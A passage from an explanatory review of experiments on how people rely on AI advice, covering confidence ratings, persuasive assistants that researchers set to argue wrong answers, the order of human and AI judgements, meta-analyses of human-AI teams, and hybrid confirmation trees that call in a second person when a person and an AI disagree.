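MCS relies on the person's confidence containing information that the AI's doesn't. Ratings collected after the advice contain less of this information because they partly reflect the AI's confidence. When the AI was in the advisor role, people's average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points for their initial judgements, but by only 3.0 points for their final decisions.

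Confidence ratings given after advice can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice at random gained more confidence in themselves than people who didn't. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis, people became more confident when the AI agreed with them. When it contradicted them, some gained confidence and others lost it, so the average fell only slightly. Many people still changed their diagnosis, so a steady confidence rating doesn't mean that the advice had no influence.

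Collecting the ratings before the advice prevents the AI's advice on a case from influencing the rating for that case. But Li and colleagues found that these ratings still drifted, because people had seen the AI's confidence on previous cases.

The loss of accuracy could be large when the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on about 42% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those. If the person's ratings drift until they match the AI's on average, and neither set of ratings helps identify who is right, MCS will choose the person's answer in about half of the disagreements. Its accuracy will be 72%, eight points below the AI alone. The same drift would also make relabelled ratings out of date.

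### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In the experiments described so far, the AI gave an answer and sometimes a confidence rating. A chatbot can also argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop taking advice from a chatbot that is consistently wrong.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students, in two conversations for others, and never for others. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student's answer to a question the student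 had been very unsure about.

Students whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They still adopted its answer on 61% of the final questions. The researchers estimated that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

The assistant defended the right answer on half of the final questions, so this 61% isn't a rate of over-reliance. But the students had no reason to expect its record to improve. When a question has two options and the assistant is always wrong, the right answer is the option it didn't choose. The assistant disagreed with the students, so its record gave them a reason to keep their own answer.

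In a second experiment without the feedback, students adopted the always-wrong assistant's final answer 89% of the time and the always-right assistant's 90% of the time.

The third experiment was a stricter test. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The final question was one that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). The assistant argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer.

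| Format | Assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Feedback protected people from the bad assistant, but students who had seen the good assistant prove right four times were more likely to accept its wrong advice than students who had received no feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference.

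The conversations persuaded far more people than the hints did. This fits Yaniv's explanation that people underweight advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. An assistant that argues for its answer supplies reasons, whether or not they are sound. In a fourth experiment, people adopted an AI's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% when the advisor was another person.

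### Why trust and reliance come apart

The students who followed an assistant they considered unreliable weren't necessarily being inconsistent. They rated its reliability in general, but whether someone switches answers on a particular question depends on how good the assistant's argument seems and how sure they are of their own answer. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by taking advice from a source they distrust. In all of these experiments, students with higher initial confidence were harder to persuade.

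Other experiments also found that general attitudes only roughly predict behaviour. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a national-security task to compare people's trust in AI with how often they switched to its answer. Switching didn't rise steadily with trust, and people generally switched more often when the AI's advice came with high confidence.

Ratings of usefulness can also mislead. On the four-point scale used by Fregosi and colleagues, people rated confident advice 2.48 on average and unconfident advice 1.87. Ratings differed much less between puzzles where the AI's confidence pointed the right way (2.21) and those where it pointed the wrong way (2.09). People's ratings therefore depended more on how sure the AI seemed than on whether its confidence was a good guide. A company that surveys its users to find out whether they rely on an AI appropriately could get the wrong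 answer.

### Advice from several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments in which 348 people predicted incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. After making an initial judgement, each person saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI gave a short written explanation and was right 70% of the time.

Panels of three AIs improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but panels of five brought no further gain. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. However, the researchers had trained all the AIs on the same data, so the AIs probably shared many errors. People with panels of five also had to read five explanations instead of three.

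The level of agreement among the AIs on the panel strongly influenced people. When the AIs broadly agreed, people over-relied on them, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance less appropriate.

A unanimous panel deserves that much influence only if its members reached their answers independently, and a person who sees only the answers can't tell whether they did. Amin and colleagues describe correlation neglect where the overlap is between the advisor and the person. Someone who assumes that a panel's members are independent makes the same mistake about overlap between the advisors.

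### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also abstain from giving advice, for example when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do receive. Participants made a series of personal-finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision, while the other learned that the AI advised selectively and received advice on only some.

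The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, so the advice was equally good in both groups. Even so, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less.

The paper attributes this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. Self-described experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound. The decline was smaller when the AI occasionally gave no advice. People who felt less knowledgeable, however, then had to face a difficult decision without help.

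The experiment shows that abstaining can make an AI more persuasive even when the cases it abstains on are arbitrary. The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If an AI's advice were often wrong, the same increase in acceptance could worsen over-reliance.

### Low stakes, forced answers and rare errors

Most of these experiments required an answer to every question, so they couldn't detect whether AI advice makes people less willing to suspend judgement. In practice, a doctor can order another test and an analyst can say that the evidence is insufficient. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that allowed people to suspend judgement. Access to AI advice almost eliminated their willingness to do so, even though the advice was usually wrong.

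Paying participants for accuracy led them to seek less advice, suspend judgement somewhat more often and give more accurate answers. They still suspended judgement much less often than people who had no AI.

Incentives in other experiments were weaker than they look. Li and colleagues offered $2 for each stage in which participants exceeded 90% accuracy. People alone were right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, so copying the AI would never have earned the middle-stage bonus. A professional responsible for a patient or a client has more reason to be careful, but may also have less time and feedback.

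Short experiments also need an AI that often makes mistakes, and in those described here it was typically wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. People who regularly see errors may stay more alert than users of a more accurate AI. But testing over-reliance on a more accurate AI takes many more cases. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and people are initially right on 70% of the cases it gets wrong, researchers would need about 7,000 decisions to observe 100 opportunities for over-reliance. A participant who judged 40 cases would usually see one error or none.

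## Experiments on the order of the steps

Most of the experiments so far used a human-first order, in which people gave an initial judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers need that judgement to see who changed their mind, but giving it may also change how people treat the advice. Many AI tools use the quicker concurrent order, showing their output along with the case. If the order affects people's decisions, results from human-first experiments may not apply to those tools.

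### Two predictions

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, could make the two orders give different results. If the AI's answer comes first, people may adjust too little from it even when it is wrong, so having people answer first should protect independent thought. But people's own answers can also become anchors, which they may then defend against good advice. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, suggests that ignoring advice and deferring to machines may both come partly from sticking to whichever answer came first.

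People who answer first should agree with the AI less often under either prediction. They should reject more wrong advice if answering first protects independent thought, and more correct advice if it makes them defensive. Overall agreement with the AI therefore can't distinguish between the two effects.

### Similar accuracy with distorted photographs

Tejeda and colleagues tested both orders with distorted photographs like those described earlier. Sixty people worked in the concurrent order and 75 others in the human-first order, each with one of three image classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of their final decisions.

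| Classifier | Concurrent | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| About as accurate | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate than people | 68% | 65% |

Statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference, but each compared only 20 people with 25. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to an order at random.

### Inferring reliance without an initial judgement

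In the concurrent order, nobody records what people would have answered alone, so Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate how often they switched to the AI's answer. It requires the same people to judge some cases without the AI, which they did for a quarter of the photographs in the concurrent experiment. The model works as follows:

1. From the unassisted photographs, it estimates each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty. Together these give p, the probability that the person would classify a particular photograph correctly alone.
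2. It estimates how each person's confidence (low, medium or high) relates to p. It can then predict how confident they would have been, without help, on the photographs they saw with the AI.
3. For those photographs, it assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability r.
4. It finds the values of r that best account for people's final decisions. The value can differ between people and depends on their confidence, the AI's confidence and the classifier.

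When the AI is right, the probability of a correct final decision is

p + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a person working alone would classify half of a set of photographs correctly, but gets 80% right when the AI's advice is correct. Then 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 × r, where r is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, so r is 0.6. This person agreed with the AI 80% of the time but switched in only 60% of disagreements.

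The model's estimates of switching in the concurrent order showed the same pattern as the switches observed in the human-first order. In both, switching depended on the person's and the AI's confidence, as described earlier, and people switched more often when the classifier was more accurate. Their switching also produced more correct answers than 87% to 97% of randomly generated switching policies would have, depending on the classifier.

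The model assumes that people form their own answer before considering the AI's, even when they see both at once. Someone anchored on the AI's answer may never form their own, so a similar value of r doesn't prove that people think the same way in both orders. The model also assumes that, at given levels of confidence, people accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. But people can often recognise a truck once the AI suggests one, which may be why the model somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped.

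### House prices with a language model

Introzzi tested both orders on the same people. About 40 people in the UK estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and descriptions. They judged 20 homes alone and then 20 in each order, and Introzzi randomized which order came first. The advice was a price and a short list of reasons from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model.

| | Average error | Average distance from the AI's estimate |
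|---|---|---|
| Person alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| Concurrent | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Human-first, final decision | £79,004 | £44,342 |
| AI alone | £66,250 | – |

Introzzi predicted that the concurrent order would make people more accurate and bring them closer to the AI's estimates, but neither difference between the orders was significant. The planned sample gave a 90% chance of detecting even a small effect on accuracy, so a large one is unlikely on this task.

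In both orders, advice reduced people's distance from the AI's estimate by about two-thirds. The students in Yaniv's experiment moved only about 27% of the way towards advice. Moving further towards the AI's estimate made sense because its average error was about half that of people's own estimates.

Some participants did better in one order and some in the other. Introzzi sorted them into five groups by their results. One group's average error was £68,757 in the human-first order and £106,300 in the concurrent order. However, sorting people by their results can produce such groups by luck alone, and each person judged only 20 homes in each order.

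### Risk scores for rearrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that people ended up closer to an algorithm's advice when they answered first. They asked 531 people online to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years of release. For each offender, participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 of the offenders, they also saw an algorithm's probability of rearrest. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the algorithm's probability either with the case or after making a first prediction.

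On average, people who answered before seeing the algorithm's probability started 18.8 percentage points away from it and ended 13.3 points away. Those who saw it from the start ended 16.1 points away. The difference between the two groups' final answers is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treated each person's 25 predictions as independent.

The yes-or-no predictions showed no such difference. They differed from the algorithm's predictions 34.6% of the time in both groups, and their accuracy was 57.6% in the human-first order and 57.4% in the concurrent order. Accuracy was a weak test here because about 58% of the offenders had no new arrest, so always predicting "no" would have been about as accurate.

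People in the human-first order may have moved closer to the algorithm's probability because they had to answer the same questions again straight after seeing it. Answering again draws attention to the probability and invites an adjustment, whereas people in the concurrent order could answer without considering it. People in the human-first order reported revising their probabilities in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the concurrent order. The human-first group also took longer, at 14.9 minutes for all 40 offenders instead of 11.4, or about eight extra seconds for each case with the algorithm.

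### Veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Eleven worked in the concurrent order and eight in the human-first order. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. A working AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle.

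Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the concurrent order. Most of this gap came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health (65% compared with 76%). For critical findings, the figures were 65% and 67%.

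The 60% cut-off helps separate the effect of the flag from what the radiologists could see for themselves, because the AI's confidence barely differs between findings just below and just above it. In the concurrent order, they marked 20% of findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it. In the human-first order, the figures were 25% and 40%. The larger jump in the concurrent order suggests that the flag itself influenced the radiologists.

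Overall accuracy was 91% in the concurrent order and 90% in the human-first order, compared with 94% for the AI. These figures are not very informative, because only about 7% of the findings were present and marking every one as absent would have been right 93% of the time. So the researchers also looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, using findings on which they expected experts to agree. The next table shows these results alongside those of an experiment on meals.

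### Interfaces that make people think first

Asking for an initial judgement is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

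The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often people made the right choice in each experiment. For the meal experiment, the figures for correct advice are calculated from the overall accuracy.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
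|---|---|---|
| X-rays, concurrent | 96% | 62% |
| X-rays, human-first | 94% | 66% |
| Meals, suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Meals, forcing designs | about 67% | 27% |

In both experiments, people did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, which gives each prediction some support. The differences in the X-ray study could be due to chance. The improvement on wrong advice in the meal experiment is much clearer, and it was larger than the loss on correct advice, so people seem to have become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI, who chose the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time.

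The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the meal questions, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong and lowered it by five points on the rest. Overall accuracy was 57% with these designs and 56% without them, which is not a significant difference. If the X-ray figures are right, answering first would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time.

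The meal results combine all three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. The researchers found no significant differences between the designs. When people chose the ingredient to replace, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, using the older definition that counts any agreement with wrong advice.

### What people thought of answering first

Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the concurrent order, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. They also rated it lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7), although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Reopening a finished diagnosis may feel like extra work even when it takes no longer overall.

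In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). People who enjoy demanding thinking gained the most from these designs when the AI was wrong, but they trusted and liked them less than the simpler designs.

The concurrent order may also make disagreement more noticeable. When radiologists marked a finding as present that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time in the concurrent order and 6% in the human-first order. A hybrid confirmation tree would make this consultation automatic.

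### Learning from the AI

The order could also affect what people learn for later cases. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's answer first, to see the evidence first, or to practise with sources alone. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

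People who saw the evidence first had about 21% lower odds of a correct judgement than those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). A drop of that size would take someone from being right 70% of the time to about 65%.

The two groups also differed in whether people committed to an initial answer, whether they could revise it and whether they received feedback, so the result can't be attributed to order alone. The AI's answers were fixed in advance and always correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether seeing the evidence first protects people from wrong advice.

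### Why the results differ

Answering first made radiologists agree with the AI less, but it moved people predicting rearrests closer to the AI's answer. It made no clear difference when people judged photographs or house prices. Expertise may partly explain these differences. A radiologist has reasons for a diagnosis and a professional stake in it, whereas someone guessing whether a stranger will be rearrested has less to defend.

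The effort of revising also differed. A radiologist had to reopen a list of 33 findings, while people predicting rearrests only had to answer two questions again. The type of answer matters too, because people can move a probability a few points towards the AI's without changing their yes-or-no prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, since people can also adjust house price estimates by small amounts, and the order made no clear difference to those estimates.

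### What the order means for each design

MCS needs the human-first order because it relies on a judgement that the AI hasn't influenced. People's reluctance to revise is not a problem for MCS, because the rule would settle the disagreements that the radiologists left unchanged.

The first judgement must also be in a form that the rule can use. In the X-ray study, the slider for the probability of each finding started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the recorded estimates were 0%. Under MCS, an untouched slider would count as complete certainty that the finding was absent, and would override the AI almost every time the AI flagged that finding. In the rearrest experiment, people predicted a rearrest in 26% of cases where they had put its probability below 50%. A rule that used only their probabilities would have reversed those answers. Asking people for an answer and then for their confidence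 in it, with no default, would avoid both problems.

An advisor design can use either order, and none of these experiments shows a clear gain in overall accuracy from answering first. Answering first is more likely to help when the AI is often wrong and people can recognise its mistakes. With a much more accurate AI, it may lower overall accuracy because it also makes people resist correct advice more. An organisation that prefers the concurrent order can monitor reliance by having people judge a random share of cases without the AI, as Tejeda and colleagues did, provided it later learns the right answers.

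## Pooled data from many studies

Experiments on AI advice differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so any one of them may give an unusual result. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and find what makes it larger or smaller. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of people working with AI. It mostly covers advisor designs, since the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems included. A newer analysis of ten datasets compares advisor designs with the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT), in which a second person settles disagreements.

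### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments that gave 370 effect sizes. The researchers expressed each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

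People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The table shows how the second comparison varied.

| Experiments | Result against the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
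| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. The result for confidence is compatible with the experiments in which informative confidence helped people, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared studies that displayed confidence with studies that didn't, regardless of how informative the confidence was.

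Results differ widely between experiments, and the average may not hold for all periods. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The baseline is also slightly too strict. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck partly determines which scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate that partner's ability.

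Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They cite experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

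### Newer studies with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents find papers, read them and extract the results, repeating the process as new studies appear. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. All the papers were on generative AI, and almost none were in the earlier analysis.

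The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrank this loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest, more than nine-tenths, can't show whether people added anything to what the AI could do without them.

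The outcomes also include speed and the quality of creative work, so −0.35 is not an estimate for yes-or-no decisions. Automation also adds a risk, because an agent can misread a paper. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong figures in the extracted results, but the samples were small.

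The two analyses differ on explanations. In the newer one, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, may reconcile the two. It found that people performed better with explained advice than with no advice, but that explanations added little to advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains.

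Feedback may matter more. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and found better results in studies that showed people the right answer after each case. Most studies gave no such feedback. Those that did may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback caused the better results.

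### Ten datasets, two ways to settle a disagreement

Frederik Andersen and colleagues proposed the HCT in *Confirmation trees* in 2023. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and the second person's answer is final.

Julian Berger and three co-authors compared this procedure with an advisor design in *Beyond AI advice*. They used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. For the advisor design, they took the final decisions of people who had received AI advice. Nobody had used the HCT in these experiments, so they simulated it from the answers of people who had worked without AI. They formed every possible ordered pair of people for each case and used the second person's answer whenever the first disagreed with the AI.

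The HCT was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows the researchers' model estimates for each dataset, which differ slightly from the raw differences.

| Task | AI's accuracy | HCT's lead over advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
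| Rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin lesions (20 dermatologists) | 83% | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin lesions (109 clinicians) | 80% | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
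| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The direction is consistent, although four of the ten intervals include zero. The pooled figure is less representative than it looks, because it almost exactly equals the average weighted by each dataset's number of cases, and more than half of the cases come from people recruited online to predict rearrest. If every dataset counts equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points.

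### What happened in the disagreements

The two designs can produce different results only when people change their minds or a second person steps in, which happens mainly when the first person and the AI disagree. They disagreed in about a third of cases.

| | Person with advice | Second person in the HCT |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of all cases) | Adopted the right answer 34% of the time | Gave the right answer 71% of the time |
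| AI wrong, first person right (13% of all cases) | Kept the right answer 80% of the time | Gave the right answer 47% of the time |

When people with advice disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answer. This protected them from wrong advice, but the AI was right in more of the disagreements than they were. Out of 100 cases with 34 disagreements, people with advice would settle about 17.5 of the 34 correctly and the HCT about 21.

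Always taking the AI's answer would also settle 21 correctly, so on these averages the HCT did no better than the AI alone. The HCT overrules the AI only if two people independently reject its answer, which happened in about 12 cases out of 100. The two people were right in about six of them.

*Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, an earlier summary of work on melanoma, explains the HCT's advantage differently, saying that people with advice copied the AI's mistakes. In the pooled data, however, people with advice resisted the AI's mistakes better than the second person did, and lost more by rejecting its correct answers.

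### Formulas for the two designs

*Beyond AI advice* includes a model that predicts the accuracy of each design from a few quantities. Let p_H be a person's accuracy alone and p_AI the AI's accuracy. When a person disagrees with the AI, the hit rate (HR) is how often they switch to its answer if it is right, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they switch if it is wrong. HR is the same as RAIR, and FAR is the rate of over-reliance, both used earlier.

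If errors are independent and people keep any answer that the AI shares, the accuracy of the advisor design is

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

and the accuracy of the HCT is

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

The first term in each formula covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements. In an advisor design, these depend on how the person responds to advice. In the HCT, they depend on whether the second person can solve the case.

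Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, which was its average across the ten datasets. With the pooled rates of 0.34 for HR and 0.20 for FAR, the calculation is:

| | Advisor design | HCT |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 0.161 × 0.80 = 0.129 | 0.161 × 0.70 = 0.113 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 0.231 × 0.34 = 0.079 | 0.231 × 0.70 = 0.162 |
| Total accuracy | 74.6% | 81.3% |

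The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. If the accuracies are reversed, so that the person is right 77% of the time and the AI 70%, and HR and FAR stay the same, accuracy with advice is 77.9%, which is better than either partner alone. In the original example, it was 2.4 points below the AI. People who respond to advice in the same way can therefore achieve complementarity with a weaker AI and miss it with a stronger one, without being any better at judging the weaker AI's advice.

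### Poor discrimination or too little trust

HR and FAR both rise when people accept more advice of every kind. To separate this tendency from the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, the researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

- **Discrimination of advice:** d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)
- **Response bias:** c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

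Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means people accept correct and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

For the pooled rates, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. The low d' means people are poor at telling good advice from bad, and the positive c means they are reluctant to take any.

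*Beyond AI advice* attributes the HCT's advantage to poor discrimination in its abstract, but gives both reasons in the main text. Applying the same measures to the second person in the HCT helps to weigh these reasons. This person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. The second person was therefore hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and differed mainly in siding with the AI much more often.

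If people with advice kept their d' of 0.43 but accepted advice as readily as the second person sided with it, they would settle 20.7 of the 34 disagreements correctly, almost as many as the HCT. Changing only how readily they accepted advice could not raise this above about 21.5, barely more than the AI's 21. People with advice therefore did worse than the AI because they were reluctant to accept its advice, but even without that reluctance, their poor discrimination would have kept them from doing much better than it. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so they may not describe any one task well.

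People's willingness to follow AI advice also seems easier to change than their ability to tell when it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases. Extra detail about the advice, together with explanations, raised this to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. The improvement came from following the AI more often, not from better telling its correct advice from its wrong advice.

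The researchers' model correctly predicted which design would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. However, they estimated HR and FAR from the same experiments whose results they were predicting, so this is weaker support for the model than it sounds.

### Why the real gap is smaller

In the worked example, the HCT leads by 6.7 points, twice the average lead across the datasets. The formula assumes that the second person is right 70% of the time in every kind of disagreement. In the data, that was true only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person was right 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. A well-made deepfake, for instance, may mislead the AI and both people.

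With the observed rates of 71% and 47%, the HCT's accuracy in the example falls from 81.3% to 77.9%. Its lead over advice falls to about three points, close to the lead found in the datasets.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, measured this overlap in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. In all six, people and the AI agreed more often than their accuracies alone would produce. In five, people agreed with one another even more often. The hybrid confirmation tree (HCT) was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset, including one where the AI was only slightly better than people.

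With independent errors, the HCT would beat the AI whenever

p_AI < p_H² ÷ [p_H² + (1 − p_H)²]

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree are right. For people who are right 70% of the time, this chance is 84%, so they could improve even on an AI that is right 80% of the time. But if people share the same misconceptions, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and the limit falls.

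Larger groups may do better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, in which mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. It attributes this to people and models making different errors.

### Skill and the choice of second person

In the five studies in which the same people judged cases with and without advice, the researchers divided people into thirds by how accurate they were without it. The HCT beat advice by 8.0 points when the first person was from the least accurate third, by 3.2 points for the middle third and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

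The second person mattered as well. The next table shows the HCT's lead over giving the first person advice.

| First person | Least accurate second person | Middle | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate third | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Most accurate third | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The researchers therefore suggest saving the best experts for disagreements. A hospital could have a trainee and an AI read every scan and call in a senior doctor only when their readings differ.

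The benefit of an expert is probably smaller than the table suggests. In the larger skin-lesion study, each clinician judged only about 14 lesions alone, so luck partly determined who counted as highly accurate. The simulation reused the same lucky answers, whereas the clinicians diagnosed the lesions again when they received advice. In that study, the HCT's lead was 8.4 points for the most accurate third and about zero for the least accurate third, the reverse of the overall pattern.

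### Advice with explanations

Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI also gave explanations, with 50,390 further judgements by 1,423 people. The researchers found the HCT more accurate in 11 of these conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

Three of the HCT's 11 wins were against conditions that showed people an explanation but not the AI's answer, so these comparisons barely test advice. In another four, the probability that the HCT led by more than one point was only slightly above 50%. The HCT's clearest win over advice that included both an answer and an explanation was on skin lesions, where it led by about three points.

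All three of the HCT's losses were on the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. A second person therefore rejects about half of the AI's correct answers in disagreements. The largest loss, of 6.0 points, was to a condition that told people how accurate the AI was. When the advice came without explanations, the HCT beat it by 6.7 points on the same reviews. If an AI is right 87% of the time and people do little better than chance, getting them to accept its advice works better than asking a second person.

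### Limits of the comparison

The simulation used people who believed they were answering alone, so people in a real HCT might behave differently. The first person could take less care, knowing that someone else will check any disagreement. A second person who knows why they have been called in could take more care, or could guess what the other two said.

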